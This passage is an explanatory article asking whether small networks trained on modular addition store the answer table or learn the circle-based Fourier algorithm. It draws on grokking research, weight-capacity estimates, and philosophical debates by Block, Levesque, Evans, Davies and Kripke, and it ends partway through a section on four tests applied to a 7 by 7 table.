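# Stored table or algorithm? How to tell what a neural network learned when a task is small enough to cover completely

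## What are these small tasks, and why do researchers use them?

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. Take a whole number p, called the modulus, add two numbers between 0 and p − 1, and keep the remainder after dividing the sum by p. A clock face does this with p = 12: five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1. For any given p there are only so many sums to ask about, and all the answers fit in one square table. For p = 7 the table has 49 entries:

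| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **5** | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **6** | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Row 5, column 4 holds 2, since 9 − 7 = 2. This table is very unusual. Liu (2023) points out in *Grokking Modular Arithmetics* that there are N^(N²) ways to fill an N by N table with N symbols. For N = 7 that is about 10^41 tables, and nearly all of them have no pattern.

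Machine-learning researchers train small neural networks to fill in the addition table, usually with a larger prime as the modulus. The two most common choices are p = 97, which gives 97 × 97 = 9,409 ordered pairs, and p = 113, which gives 12,769. "Ordered" means that (5, 4) and (4, 5) count as two inputs, although they have the same answer. Some experiments use smaller tables. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses p = 23, which gives 529 pairs. Others replace addition with subtraction, multiplication or division modulo p, or replace the numbers with the 120 ways of shuffling five objects, where the "sum" of two shuffles is one followed by the other. In each case the inputs form a finite domain, a set small enough to list completely, so a computer can run the network on every input.

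### What the network receives and returns

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's answers are from the right ones.

The network receives the number 5 as a symbol rather than a quantity, usually in "one-hot" form, a list of p entries that are all 0 except for a single 1. With p = 7, the number 5 becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. This list doesn't show that 5 is next to 6 or larger than 2. The network's first layer turns each symbol into a list of learned numbers, called its embedding, and anything the embedding reflects about 5 has to come from the sums that include 5. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compare the task to solving a Sudoku, since some squares of the table hold symbols and the network must fill in the blanks.

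They also point out that multiplication modulo 5, leaving out zero, is the same table as addition modulo 4 with the numbers renamed. Each number can be written as a power of 2: 1 = 2⁰, 2 = 2¹, 4 = 2², and 3 = 2³ (because 8 leaves a remainder of 3). For example, 3 × 4 becomes 2³ × 2², and the exponents add to 5, which is 1 modulo 4. The answer is 2¹ = 2, the remainder of 12 after division by 5. If a network receives only unrelated symbols, the two tasks are indistinguishable.

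The network outputs p scores, one for each possible answer, and its answer is the one with the highest score. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, it outputs seven scores and is right if the score for 2 is the highest.

Before training, the experimenter normally splits the table at random into a training set and a held-out set, which many papers call the test or validation set. The held-out set is used only to check the result, not to train the network. The training fraction is the share of all possible pairs in the training set. In the best-known experiment on the p = 113 table, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a training fraction of 30 percent in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, so the network trained on about 3,800 pairs and was tested on the other 8,900 or so.

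Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses a small example to show how held-out data can distinguish a stored table from an algorithm. Suppose the training set for addition modulo 5 contains 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A mechanism that stores those three facts and one that adds both get the whole training set right, but only the one that adds can work out the held-out sum, 2 + 4 = 1.

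The main reason for using small tables, according to *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026), is that a finite table lets the experimenter evaluate every held-out input exactly, whereas a test of a language model can cover only a sample of inputs. Zhao adds that the training and held-out pairs come from the same table, so a network that fails on the held-out pairs cannot have failed because the test was of a different kind. The fraction of the table used for training still has a large effect on the outcome.

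Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step, which favours solutions with small weights. Nanda and colleagues used a setting that shrinks weights by 0.1 percent per step, so a weight that receives no other updates loses half its size in about 700 steps. Ablation means removing a component from a trained network, or setting its output to zero, to see how the network's behaviour changes. If the behaviour being studied disappears, the component was necessary under the conditions of the test, though Zhao cautions that on other inputs something else might have compensated for the loss.

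### Grokking

These tables became a research subject in January 2022, when Power and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, reported something odd about them. Their main example was division modulo 97, where x / y means the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 3 / 5 modulo 7 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10 leaves a remainder of 3. Division by zero has no answer, which leaves 97 × 96 = 9,312 problems, and the team used half of them for training. (Researchers still use this set-up. The network in *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) trains on 4,656 of the same 9,312 problems.) Their network was a small transformer, an architecture also used in language models, with two layers and roughly 400,000 weights outside the embeddings.

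Within about 1,000 training steps, the network answered the training problems almost perfectly. On the held-out problems, it did little better than guessing for another hundred thousand steps. Then the held-out accuracy began to climb, and it came close to perfect only near step one million. By the usual rules of thumb, an engineer would have stopped the run long before then, because a network that fits its training data but fails on new data has overfitted.

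According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours. In Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), team leader Alethea Power explains that the colleague in charge of the run had gone on vacation and forgotten to stop it. The team named the effect they found "grokking", after Robert Heinlein's word for understanding a thing completely. The literature since then has used the word for when a network fits its training data early but answers held-out inputs correctly only much later.

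The million-step run was deliberately extreme. The team used no weight decay, to show how late the change can come. With weight decay, the networks needed less than half as much training data as with most of the other training methods the team tried. Nanda and colleagues later found no grokking in their own set-up without weight decay or similar pressure on the weights. The experiments differed in task, network and how much of the training data each step used, and any of these might explain the different results.

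On one table, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks of Power and colleagues never got the held-out entries right within the time allowed, even with 95 percent of the table in training. They had only memorized the training entries. So these networks do sometimes only store what they are given, even on tasks that look much like the ones they solve.

Five years on, researchers can produce grokking routinely. In *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 had memorized its training pairs by about epoch 500 (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and generalized between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. In *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026), a full run of 40,000 epochs on the addition table modulo 113 took 3.7 minutes on a single graphics card. The delay depends on the training setup and the architecture.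 In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) report that a network with too little weight decay only memorizes, one with more generalizes late, and one with more still generalizes right away. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) removes the delay by building the symmetries of modular addition into the network's architecture.

### Numbers as angles

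If such a network does more than store answers, it could be using a procedure that needs only a circle. Almost every paper on the subject mentions this procedure.

The numbers 0 to 6 can be placed evenly around a circle, 360 / 7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart, so that 1 sits at 51.4 degrees, 2 at 102.9, and so on. Adding the angles for 5 and 4 gives 257.1 + 205.7 ≈ 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. Because a full turn returns to the same point, adding the angles gives the remainder after division by 7 without a separate step.

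A network cannot turn a dial, but it can multiply and add. The position of a number on the circle amounts to two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle, and two school identities give the coordinates of the sum from those of the parts:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The coordinates of 5 are (−0.22, −0.97), and those of 4 are (−0.90, −0.43). By the identities, the cosine of the sum is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22 and its sine is (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97, which are the coordinates of 2.

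What remains is to turn a position back into an answer. The procedure gives each candidate answer c a score, the cosine of the angle between c and the computed position. In general form, with 2π standing for a full turn:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c) / p)

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Since p is prime and k is smaller than p, this happens for exactly one candidate, the c that equals a + b modulo p. The number k is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers go around the circle. They go around once with k = 1, and twice with k = 2 because they are spaced twice as far apart. A pattern in a network that rises and falls as a sine or cosine of the input number at one of these frequencies is called a Fourier feature, after the mathematician Joseph Fourier, who analysed functions as sums of waves.

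Here are the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7 at each of the three distinct frequencies (k = 4, 5 and 6 repeat them):

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

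Any one row already picks out 2. But with a single frequency, the right answer leads by a small margin, which gets much smaller as p grows. At p = 113 the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.998, so a slight inaccuracy anywhere in the network could make a wrong answer score highest. Adding up several frequencies widens the margin, because the right answer scores 1 in every row, while the closest wrong answers differ from row to row and cancel out. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe this as adding on several circles that turn at different speeds and keeping the peak they all share.

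This procedure needs far less storage than a table. For p = 113, it stores the positions of 113 numbers on each of a few circles and reuses them for all 12,769 pairs. Nanda and colleagues found sines and cosines of this kind, at five frequencies, in the weights of their network. When they ablated those five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance.

### Storing or adding

Such a network has 400,000 weights, which is plenty of room to memorize a few thousand arbitrary answers. When Power and colleagues scrambled the answers to as many as 3,000 training examples, the networks still learned every scrambled answer.

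So the question is this. The network gets the whole table right: did it store the table, or did it learn to add?

Whether a network has stored a table or learned an algorithm matters beyond arithmetic because the networks trained on these tasks are the best understood. Pearce and colleagues call modular addition the fruit fly of grokking, and the networks are small enough for a researcher to chart every weight. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) calls it "a standard testbed" for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally. People who want to show that neural networks learn real procedures turn to it first. He et al. state that the network "does not learn a lookup table", and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change during training as a "transition from rote memorization to principled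 understanding". Queloz and Beckmann cite the circuit that the network learns in an argument about when a doctor or a judge may trust an AI system on an untested case. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) says the dispute over whether networks memorize or generalize has long stood in for the dispute over whether they understand anything.

Some of the people closest to the work are more guarded. Neel Nanda, reviewing his own write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, says its main achievement was proving that a researcher can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network at all, and adds that people often overrate it. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" of what today's networks do. Both cautions concern how far the result applies to larger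 systems, rather than the earlier step of concluding from a table full of right answers that the network adds.

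## Why can perfect answers on every input not settle the question?

Suppose someone hands over a finished network for the addition table modulo 113, with no record of its training. A computer runs it on all 12,769 pairs in a moment, and every answer is right. No test of behaviour can go better than that, and the network could still be reading its answers off a list. The argument for this doesn't depend on anything about neural networks:

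1. Anyone can write out a finite domain in full, and so can write any function on it as a list, with one line for each input and the answer beside it.
2. A mechanism that looks inputs up in a correct list gives the right answer every time. So does a mechanism that calculates correctly.
3. The two mechanisms therefore agree on every input in the domain.
4. Testing behaviour means choosing inputs and looking at the answers. After the last input there is nothing left to choose, and the two mechanisms have not differed anywhere.

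Two mechanisms that give the same output on every input in a domain are extensionally equivalent. The term comes from logic, where a function's extension is the full set of its inputs paired with their outputs, regardless of how the outputs are computed. Any finite function can be stored as a table, however elaborate the process that normally computes it, so perfect answers on every input can't show whether a network learned a table or an algorithm. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point about language models, which some people have taken to be enormous look-up tables.

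The argument works only if the domain is finite. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) compares ways of multiplying ordinary whole numbers. A table of single-digit products takes about 700 bits (a bit is one yes-or-no choice), and a 100 by 100 table takes about 70,000. The school method takes about 800, because it needs only the single-digit table and some rules for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. Anyone who suspects a stored table can test for one by asking for a product outside it.

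Addition modulo 113 has no larger numbers to test the network on, because the number after 112 is 0. The network's input has 113 slots for each number being added, one for each value from 0 to 112. An experimenter could put one half in the slot for 5 and one half in the slot for 6, and the network would return some scores, but the addition table has no right answer to compare them with. Response time might reveal that a person is looking answers up, but it doesn't help here, since a network of this kind does the same number of multiplications for every input.

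Right answers on pairs held out of training would be evidence that the network learned some kind of rule. But that evidence depends on knowing which pairs were held out, and that can't be determined from the 12,769 right answers alone. If all the pairs were in the training set, there is no such evidence.

### A network that stores any table

So a stored list would give the right answer on every input. A neural network can be such a list, because its architecture does not force it to calculate. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) show this with a short construction in an appendix to *Feature emergence via margin maximization*.

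Their network has a single layer of neurons between the input and the scores. Each neuron has three lists of p weights: u for the first number, v for the second, and w for the answers. Because the inputs are one-hot, the pair (a, b) simply picks out the weights u_a and v_b. The neuron adds them, squares the result, and multiplies it by w_c to get its contribution to the score of answer c:

(u_a + v_b)² · w_c

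Storing one cell of the table takes two of these neurons. Take 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. In the first neuron, u is 1 at position 5 and v is 1 at position 4, with 0 everywhere else. The second neuron is the same except that v is −1 at position 4. Both connect only to answer 2, the first with weight 1/4 and the second with weight −1/4. This is what the two neurons compute for four different inputs:

| Input | First neuron | Second neuron | Difference | Added to the score of 2 |
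|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | (1 + 1)² = 4 | (1 − 1)² = 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 and 1 | (1 + 0)² = 1 | (1 + 0)² = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | (0 + 1)² = 1 | (0 − 1)² = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | (0 + 0)² = 0 | (0 + 0)² = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every other input falls under one of these four cases. The general reason is the identity (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. x is 1 only when the first number is 5, and y is 1 only when the second number is 4, so xy is 1 in one cell of the table and 0 in the others.

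With one such pair of neurons for every cell, the network gives the listed answer a score of 1 and every other answer a score of 0. That takes 2p² neurons, which is 98 for p = 7 and 25,538 for p = 113. The construction never uses addition. In the example, the answer 2 only determines where the output weights go, and moving those weights to answer 6 would make the network wrong on 5 + 4 without changing the other 48 sums. The same method works for any table, including one filled in at random.

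Morwani and colleagues prove that networks of exactly this kind can also add, and that 4(p − 1) neurons, or 448 for p = 113, are enough to do it with the cosine waves of the circle procedure. So the same architecture can either add or store a table, and both networks answer every input correctly. Morwani and colleagues say training does not reach the stored-table network because its margin is lower (the right answer leads by less at equal total weight size). That would be a reason to expect the network that adds, but nobody could learn it from the answers alone.

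Comparing the scores doesn't settle the question either, because a stored-table network can be built to match them. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the circle procedure with all three frequencies gave the right answer a score of 3 and every wrong answer −0.5, while the stored-table network gives 1 and 0. But the output weights can be any numbers. Suppose the first neuron of the pair has the circle procedure's seven scores, each divided by 4, as its output weights, and the second neuron has the same weights with the signs reversed. The pair then returns exactly the circle procedure's scores on that cell, and still nothing on any other. The same method works for the less tidy scores of a trained network. For p = 113 it means storing 113 scores for each cell, about 1.4 million in all, which is wasteful but still a stored table.

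### Is there room for the table?

For p = 113, the construction has about 8.7 million weights, but only 76,614 of them are nonzero. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied has 512 neurons, too few to store the table this way. But there may be more compact ways to store it, so the fair comparison is between the information in the table and the information the weights can hold.

Each entry in the table is one of 113 numbers, which takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits. The whole table comes to 12,769 × 6.82, or about 87,000 bits. That is 11 kilobytes, less than a small photograph. The published sizes of the transformer give its weight count:

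| Part of the network | Size | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of 113 numbers and the equals sign | 114 × 128 | 14,592 |
| Embedding of the three positions | 3 × 128 | 384 |
| Attention, four heads | 4 × 4 × 32 × 128 | 65,536 |
| Layer of 512 neurons, in and out | 2 × 128 × 512 | 131,072 |
| Output scores | 128 × 113 | 14,464 |
| Total | | 226,048 |

So the network would have to hold a little under 0.4 bits per weight to store the entire table.

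Several groups have measured how much data a network can store per weight. They train networks on random data, which has no rule to learn and so must be stored, and add more until the network can't store any more. The lowest figure comes from the setup closest to this task. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used small transformers with the vocabulary of the p = 113 table and found that each extra weight added about 0.785 bits of storage. Their networks had between roughly 5,500 and 21,000 weights. If the rate holds for a network ten times larger, with 226,000 weights, that network can store about 177,000 bits, twice what the table needs. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated 3.6 bits per weight for models in the GPT family. At that rate, the same 226,000 weights could store the table nine times over.

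One experiment comes close to a direct demonstration. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) filled a 96 by 96 table with 9,216 random entries and searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn them all. By their formula for network size, it had about 33,600 weights, so it stored about 1.8 bits per weight. The table has almost the same shape as the addition table modulo 97 but has no rule. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues is nearly seven times as large as this one, and the addition table modulo 113 holds only about 1.4 times as much information as the random table.

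Capacity therefore doesn't rule out storage, but it isn't evidence for storage either, because a network with room to store a list may not do so. Song and Ye found that many networks with more than enough capacity for the training data never memorized it first. These networks got the held-out problems right as soon as they got the training problems right.

The count looks more promising for very small networks, since a network too small to hold a table can't be storing it. Song and Ye trained networks on half of the division table for various primes, including 113. The smallest networks that got nearly every problem right, including the held-out ones, had slightly fewer weights than they would need to store the training half alone, assuming 0.785 bits per weight. Song and Ye take this as a sign that training found something more compact than a list of the answers.

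Having fewer weights than the threshold is a good sign that a network learned an algorithm, but the threshold depends on the storage rate, and 0.785 bits per weight is what their networks stored under one training method rather than an upper limit. For p = 113 the threshold is about 55,000 weights. A network with 50,000 would have to store 1.7 bits per weight to list all 12,656 division problems, and Basareh and colleagues, who tuned the training much more heavily, got about 2. The theoretical limit is higher still. They cite a proof that a transformer can memorize N facts with a number of weights that grows only as the square root of N, apart from logarithmic factors.

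### Block's table and Levesque's book

Philosophers had a similar dispute about conversation, rather than arithmetic, decades before grokking. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine for a one-hour test. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team of programmers writes down all the sensible ones, perhaps with the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. At each turn, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the messages typed so far, picks one at random, and types the next sentence from it.

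Block's machine gives a sensible reply to whatever the judge types. Block still concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

Block's argument needs only a machine that is logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He therefore rejected the objection that the machine would be too large, although he calculated the size himself. With 100 sentences in an hour and 10¹⁵ meaningful choices for each, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

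The computer scientist Hector Levesque thought that how a system gets its answers does matter. Levesque (2009), in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, describes a Summation Room, in which a person who can't add must return the sums of lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A in the room has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on, twenty levels deep. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, then to the section for the second, and continues until they find the sum. This person is not adding. But Book A needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, and by Levesque's figure the universe has about 10¹⁰⁰ atoms. A partial copy with 10²⁰ entries would have only a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a random list.

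Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It contains a 10 by 10 table of the sums of single digits and four procedures, each built on the one before. The first looks up two digits in the table. The second adds a digit to a three-digit number using three look-ups. To add 7 to 158, the person looks up 7 and 8, finds 15, and writes down the 5. They then look up the carried 1 and the middle digit 5, find 06, and write down the 6. Finally, they look up the carried 0 and the leading 1 and find 01, which gives 165. The third procedure repeats this down a column of twenty digits, and the fourth works through the columns from right to left, carrying as it goes.

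Levesque says that someone who memorizes Book B has learned to add, whether or not they realize it. He concludes that once a table is too big to exist, the only way to get the sums right is to take the numbers apart and work on the pieces, which we would call adding.

Book B also contains a stored table, so having a table can't be what disqualifies Book A. The table's size alone doesn't decide it either. Levesque also describes a book with a 100 by 100 table that handles two digits at a time, and another that relies on a device holding the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, which he puts at the limit of what anyone could build. He argues that somebody who uses the device repeatedly to work through a list of twenty numbers is still adding, in an unusual base.

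Levesque concedes, importantly for modular addition, that people can produce the right behaviour by look-up when the task is small enough, and that his argument applies only to larger tasks. If the whole task were to add two ten-digit numbers, and the person did it with a single look-up on the device, he would not call it adding, even though every answer would be right.

The table for addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 entries, while Levesque thinks a table with 10²⁰ entries could just about be built. At 450 answers to a page, it would fill fewer than thirty pages, and a person in a room with that booklet could answer every question without being able to add. Block had to rely on a machine that is possible only in principle, but for this task such a machine is easy to build.

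A stored table is plausible in these tasks because they use small primes for convenience. Modulo 997, the table would take about 9.9 million bits. The same transformer, with its embedding and output layers extended to fit the extra numbers, would have about 450,000 weights, so each would have to hold 22 bits. That is six times the highest measured rate, so it would be very hard to believe that the network stored a separate entry for every sum.

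Block points out that a behavioural test with an added condition about size no longer tests only behaviour. For example, a rule that a system must produce the right outputs without an explosively large search also restricts what happens inside the system. Counting a network's weights goes beyond behaviour for the same reason.

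## If behaviour is the same, what makes one mechanism a table and another an algorithm?

A cyclist who rounds a corner without falling moves as a complicated set of physics equations describes, though few cyclists know the equations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* uses this example to ask whether the rules linguists write to describe what English speakers say also describe something inside the speakers, or only fit the results, as the equations fit the cyclist. W. V. Quine pressed this question in 1970, according to Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025). Many different sets of rules fit the same sentences, and if nobody can find a set of rules by examining the speaker, it is hard to see what makes one set the right one.

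The rule "add and take the remainder" fits a network that adds and a network that stores the addition table equally well, so it doesn't show which mechanism a network uses.

### One hundred axioms or twenty-one

Gareth Evans gave the best-known answer to Quine's question in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981). He imagined a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on), in which each sentence joins one predicate to one name. If a names John and F means "is bald", then Fa means that John is bald. The language's 100 sentences would fill a 10 by 10 table, as sums fill an addition table.

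A theory of meaning for this language is a set of basic statements, or axioms, from which the meaning of every sentence follows. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, describes the two theories that Evans compared. One has 100 axioms and lists what each sentence means. Ten of the other's 21 axioms specify who each name refers to, ten specify the condition each predicate expresses, and the last makes a sentence true if the person named meets the condition. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so asking a speaker what the sentences mean can't provide evidence for one over the other.

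Evans distinguished the two theories by reading each as a claim about causes. On this reading, the list implies that a speaker has 100 separate inner states, one behind each sentence. The shorter theory implies that the speaker has 20, one for each name and predicate. Understanding any sentence involves two of these states, and each state is used in understanding ten sentences.

Evans thought that a good enough account of the brain would settle which theory is right, but that other evidence is available sooner. A speaker with a shared state for "a" should understand a new sentence about John after meeting its two words in other sentences. If that speaker loses one sentence containing "a" through forgetting, illness or injury, they should tend to lose the others too. A speaker with 100 separate states could lose "John is bald" and keep everything else.

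Martin Davies later generalized the idea. He asked whether, when several inputs and outputs share a pattern, one mechanism inside the system "operates as a causal common factor" for all of them. Budding applies this to neural networks and contrasts it with a network that has memorized its data, where a separate process leads from each input to its output. Changing a common factor should change every output that depends on it, while changing a memorized pair should change only that pair. Budding's main example is an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The model's answers to related questions changed to match. When the edit moved the tower to Berlin, for instance, the model's walking route to it passed the Brandenburg Gate.

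Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his standard. A network's internal pattern for the word "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he saw no single property of the input that could trigger the same process each time. Budding replies that transformers place similar inputs close together, and that this is enough. Modular addition avoids the problem, because the number 5 switches on the same input slot in every sum. But that is also true of a network that stores the table, so it is not evidence for either mechanism.

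### A stored table that fails like a theory

In 1987 Davies published a case in *Mind* in which patterns of loss are misleading. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a post on the blog In the Space of Reasons, describes it. A speaker stores the meanings of all 100 sentences as a plain list, in a 10 by 10 block of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient reach the cells along supply lines that match the names and predicates. When a line fails, the speaker loses a whole group of sentences at once, exactly as if they had forgotten a name, even though they have only the list.

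Davies thought the problem was that the supply lines do not depend on what the cells contain. He therefore added the condition that if the speaker revises their view of what "a" refers to, all ten sentences with "a" should change accordingly. Revision can also separate the 21-axiom theory from a third theory, with 20 axioms, that builds the rule for combining words into each of the ten predicate axioms. Someone with the 21-axiom theory could change how words combine in every sentence by revising one axiom, while someone with the 20-axiom theory would have to revise ten. The difference between 20 and 21 axioms is the one in the subtitle of Davies's paper, "Can a 5% Difference Matter?"

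According to the blog post, revision probably does not close the gap, because if nutrients can imitate the pattern of loss, some other arrangement might imitate the pattern of revision. The tests below show that this is right for neural networks.

Wright accepts that evidence about learning and loss would be highly significant, but denies that it favours a theory of meaning. Someone could account for all the evidence by keeping the list of 100 sentences and adding a causal claim, such as "a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains a", without any axiom about what "a" refers to. Wright also noticed that Evans counted 20 states for 21 axioms. The axiom that combines names with predicates has no state of its own, although the theory would be useless without it. Wright also found it circular that Evans defined the states for names by what they do in combination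 with the states for predicates, and the states for predicates by what they do in combination with the states for names.

The first objection barely affects the question about networks. Someone who accepts a list of 49 sums, plus the claim that one part of the network is used in every sum with 5, has already distinguished a stored table from something else. Wright instead disputes whether the evidence shows that the part is *about* the number 5. The missing twenty-first state is also less of a problem in a network, because the step that combines the two numbers consists of particular multiplications that a researcher can find and damage.

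Davies defended Evans against Wright. Alexander Miller's *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) defends the requirement that a theory mirror the causal structure of the speaker's ability. Miller also argues that Wright's own alternative presupposes this requirement.

### What a system computes and how

As an alternative, Wright suggests that to explain how a homing pigeon gets home, a theorist should first write a program that turns what the bird can sense into a direction to fly, and then ask how a body could carry out that program. The body's states need not match the program's axioms one to one.

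David Marr had drawn a similar division in *Vision* (1982), using a cash register as an example. The top level covers what the machine computes and why, which for a cash register is addition. The middle level covers how it represents numbers and the steps it takes to add them, for instance using decimal digits and carrying from the right. The bottom level covers the physical parts, such as notched wheels or electronic circuits. A researcher with a finished network for the 7 by 7 table already has the 49 right answers, which fix the function at the top level, and a file of every weight, which is close to the bottom level. The dispute over tables and algorithms is about the middle level.

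The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave a standard for the middle level in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). He called extensionally equivalent systems weakly equivalent. They are strongly equivalent if they also go through the same steps, built from the same basic operations. In people, response times are one source of evidence, since two systems that follow the same procedure should slow down on the same problems. Response times don't help with these networks, as the last section explained. The definition also depends on what counts as a basic operation. The storing and adding networks of Morwani and colleagues use the same kind of neuron, so at that level of detail they go through the same kinds of steps and differ only in their weights. Any difference in procedure has to be found at a coarser level, by checking which parts of the network serve which inputs.

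### Which function, and which procedure

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains a puzzle that looks like the same problem. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers below 57. Kripke defines an operation called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so every sum the person has done fits both addition and quus. When they are asked for 68 + 57 and answer 125, a sceptic objects that they had always meant quus by "plus" and should have answered 5.

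Kripke's doubt is about which function a person has been following, and it depends on cases nobody has tried. Budding distinguishes it from the doubt raised by Block's machine, where two systems fit the same rule through very different processing. Budding's example of Kripke's doubt is a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. The network may fit a rule about ears or a rule about pupils, and the two rules would classify a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils differently.

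Both doubts arise when a network has been tested on only part of the addition table. Testing it on the whole table removes Kripke's doubt, because any rule that differs from addition modulo 7 must give a different answer in at least one of the 49 cells. Once all 49 have been checked, there is no untested sum like Kripke's 68 + 57. The test still doesn't show whether the network looks up 5 + 4 = 2 in a separate entry or computes it from parts it also uses for other sums.

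Kripke's sceptic would not be satisfied, because he asks what a person *meant*, and Kripke argues that even a complete account of how that person would respond does not settle this. But a network can store or calculate without meaning anything.

### Four tests on a 7 by 7 table

An intensional criterion tests how a mechanism produces its outputs. The debate over Evans's language suggests three such criteria, and Levesque's argument about size suggests a fourth. Two networks illustrate all four. The storage network is the 98-neuron network from the last section, which has two neurons for each cell. The circle network carries out the angle procedure on all three circles and, like the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, uses one set of positions for both numbers.

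The first test is whether different cells share parts. In the circle network, the position of 5 is used in 13 sums (the seven in row 5 and the seven in column 5, with 5 + 5 counted once), and the step that combines two positions is used in all 49. In the storage network, each pair of neurons affects the scores in only one cell. The test has to measure effects on the scores, because recording only which neurons are active would show plenty of sharing even in a pure stored table. For example, the first neuron for 5 + 4 gives a nonzero output on all 13 sums with 5 first or 4 second, but its partner cancels it on 12 of them.

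The second test is to damage the network. If a researcher removes the pair of neurons for 5 + 4, the storage network gives all seven answers a score of 0 on that sum and still gets the other 48 sums right.

The circle network combines positions using the identities for the cosine and sine of a sum. In both identities, the sine of the second angle appears only in the second term. If damage removes both of those terms, the network's only information about the second number is the cosine of its angle. That cosine is the same for a number and its negative, so the network's output is the same for 4 and −4. On 5 + 4, the answers 2 (which is 5 + 4) and 1 (which is 5 − 4) tie with a score of 1.25, and the other five answers score −0.5. The sum and the difference tie in this way in 42 of the 49 cells. The network still gets the other seven right because their second number is 0, and adding 0 gives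 the same result as subtracting it. The damage therefore affects a whole family of answers, and anyone who knows the procedure could predict the mistakes.

Damage to the input slots doesn't count, for the reason Davies gave. All seven sums in row 5 reach the storage network through one slot, so cutting that slot blanks the whole row. Revision has the same weakness. If a researcher gives the slot for 5 the weights of the slot for 6, the network answers every sum 5 + b as if it were 6 + b. Seven answers change together in an orderly way, even though the network only stores a list. Relabelling the outputs can produce the same effect. The test is informative only about the parts between reading the numbers and reporting the answer.

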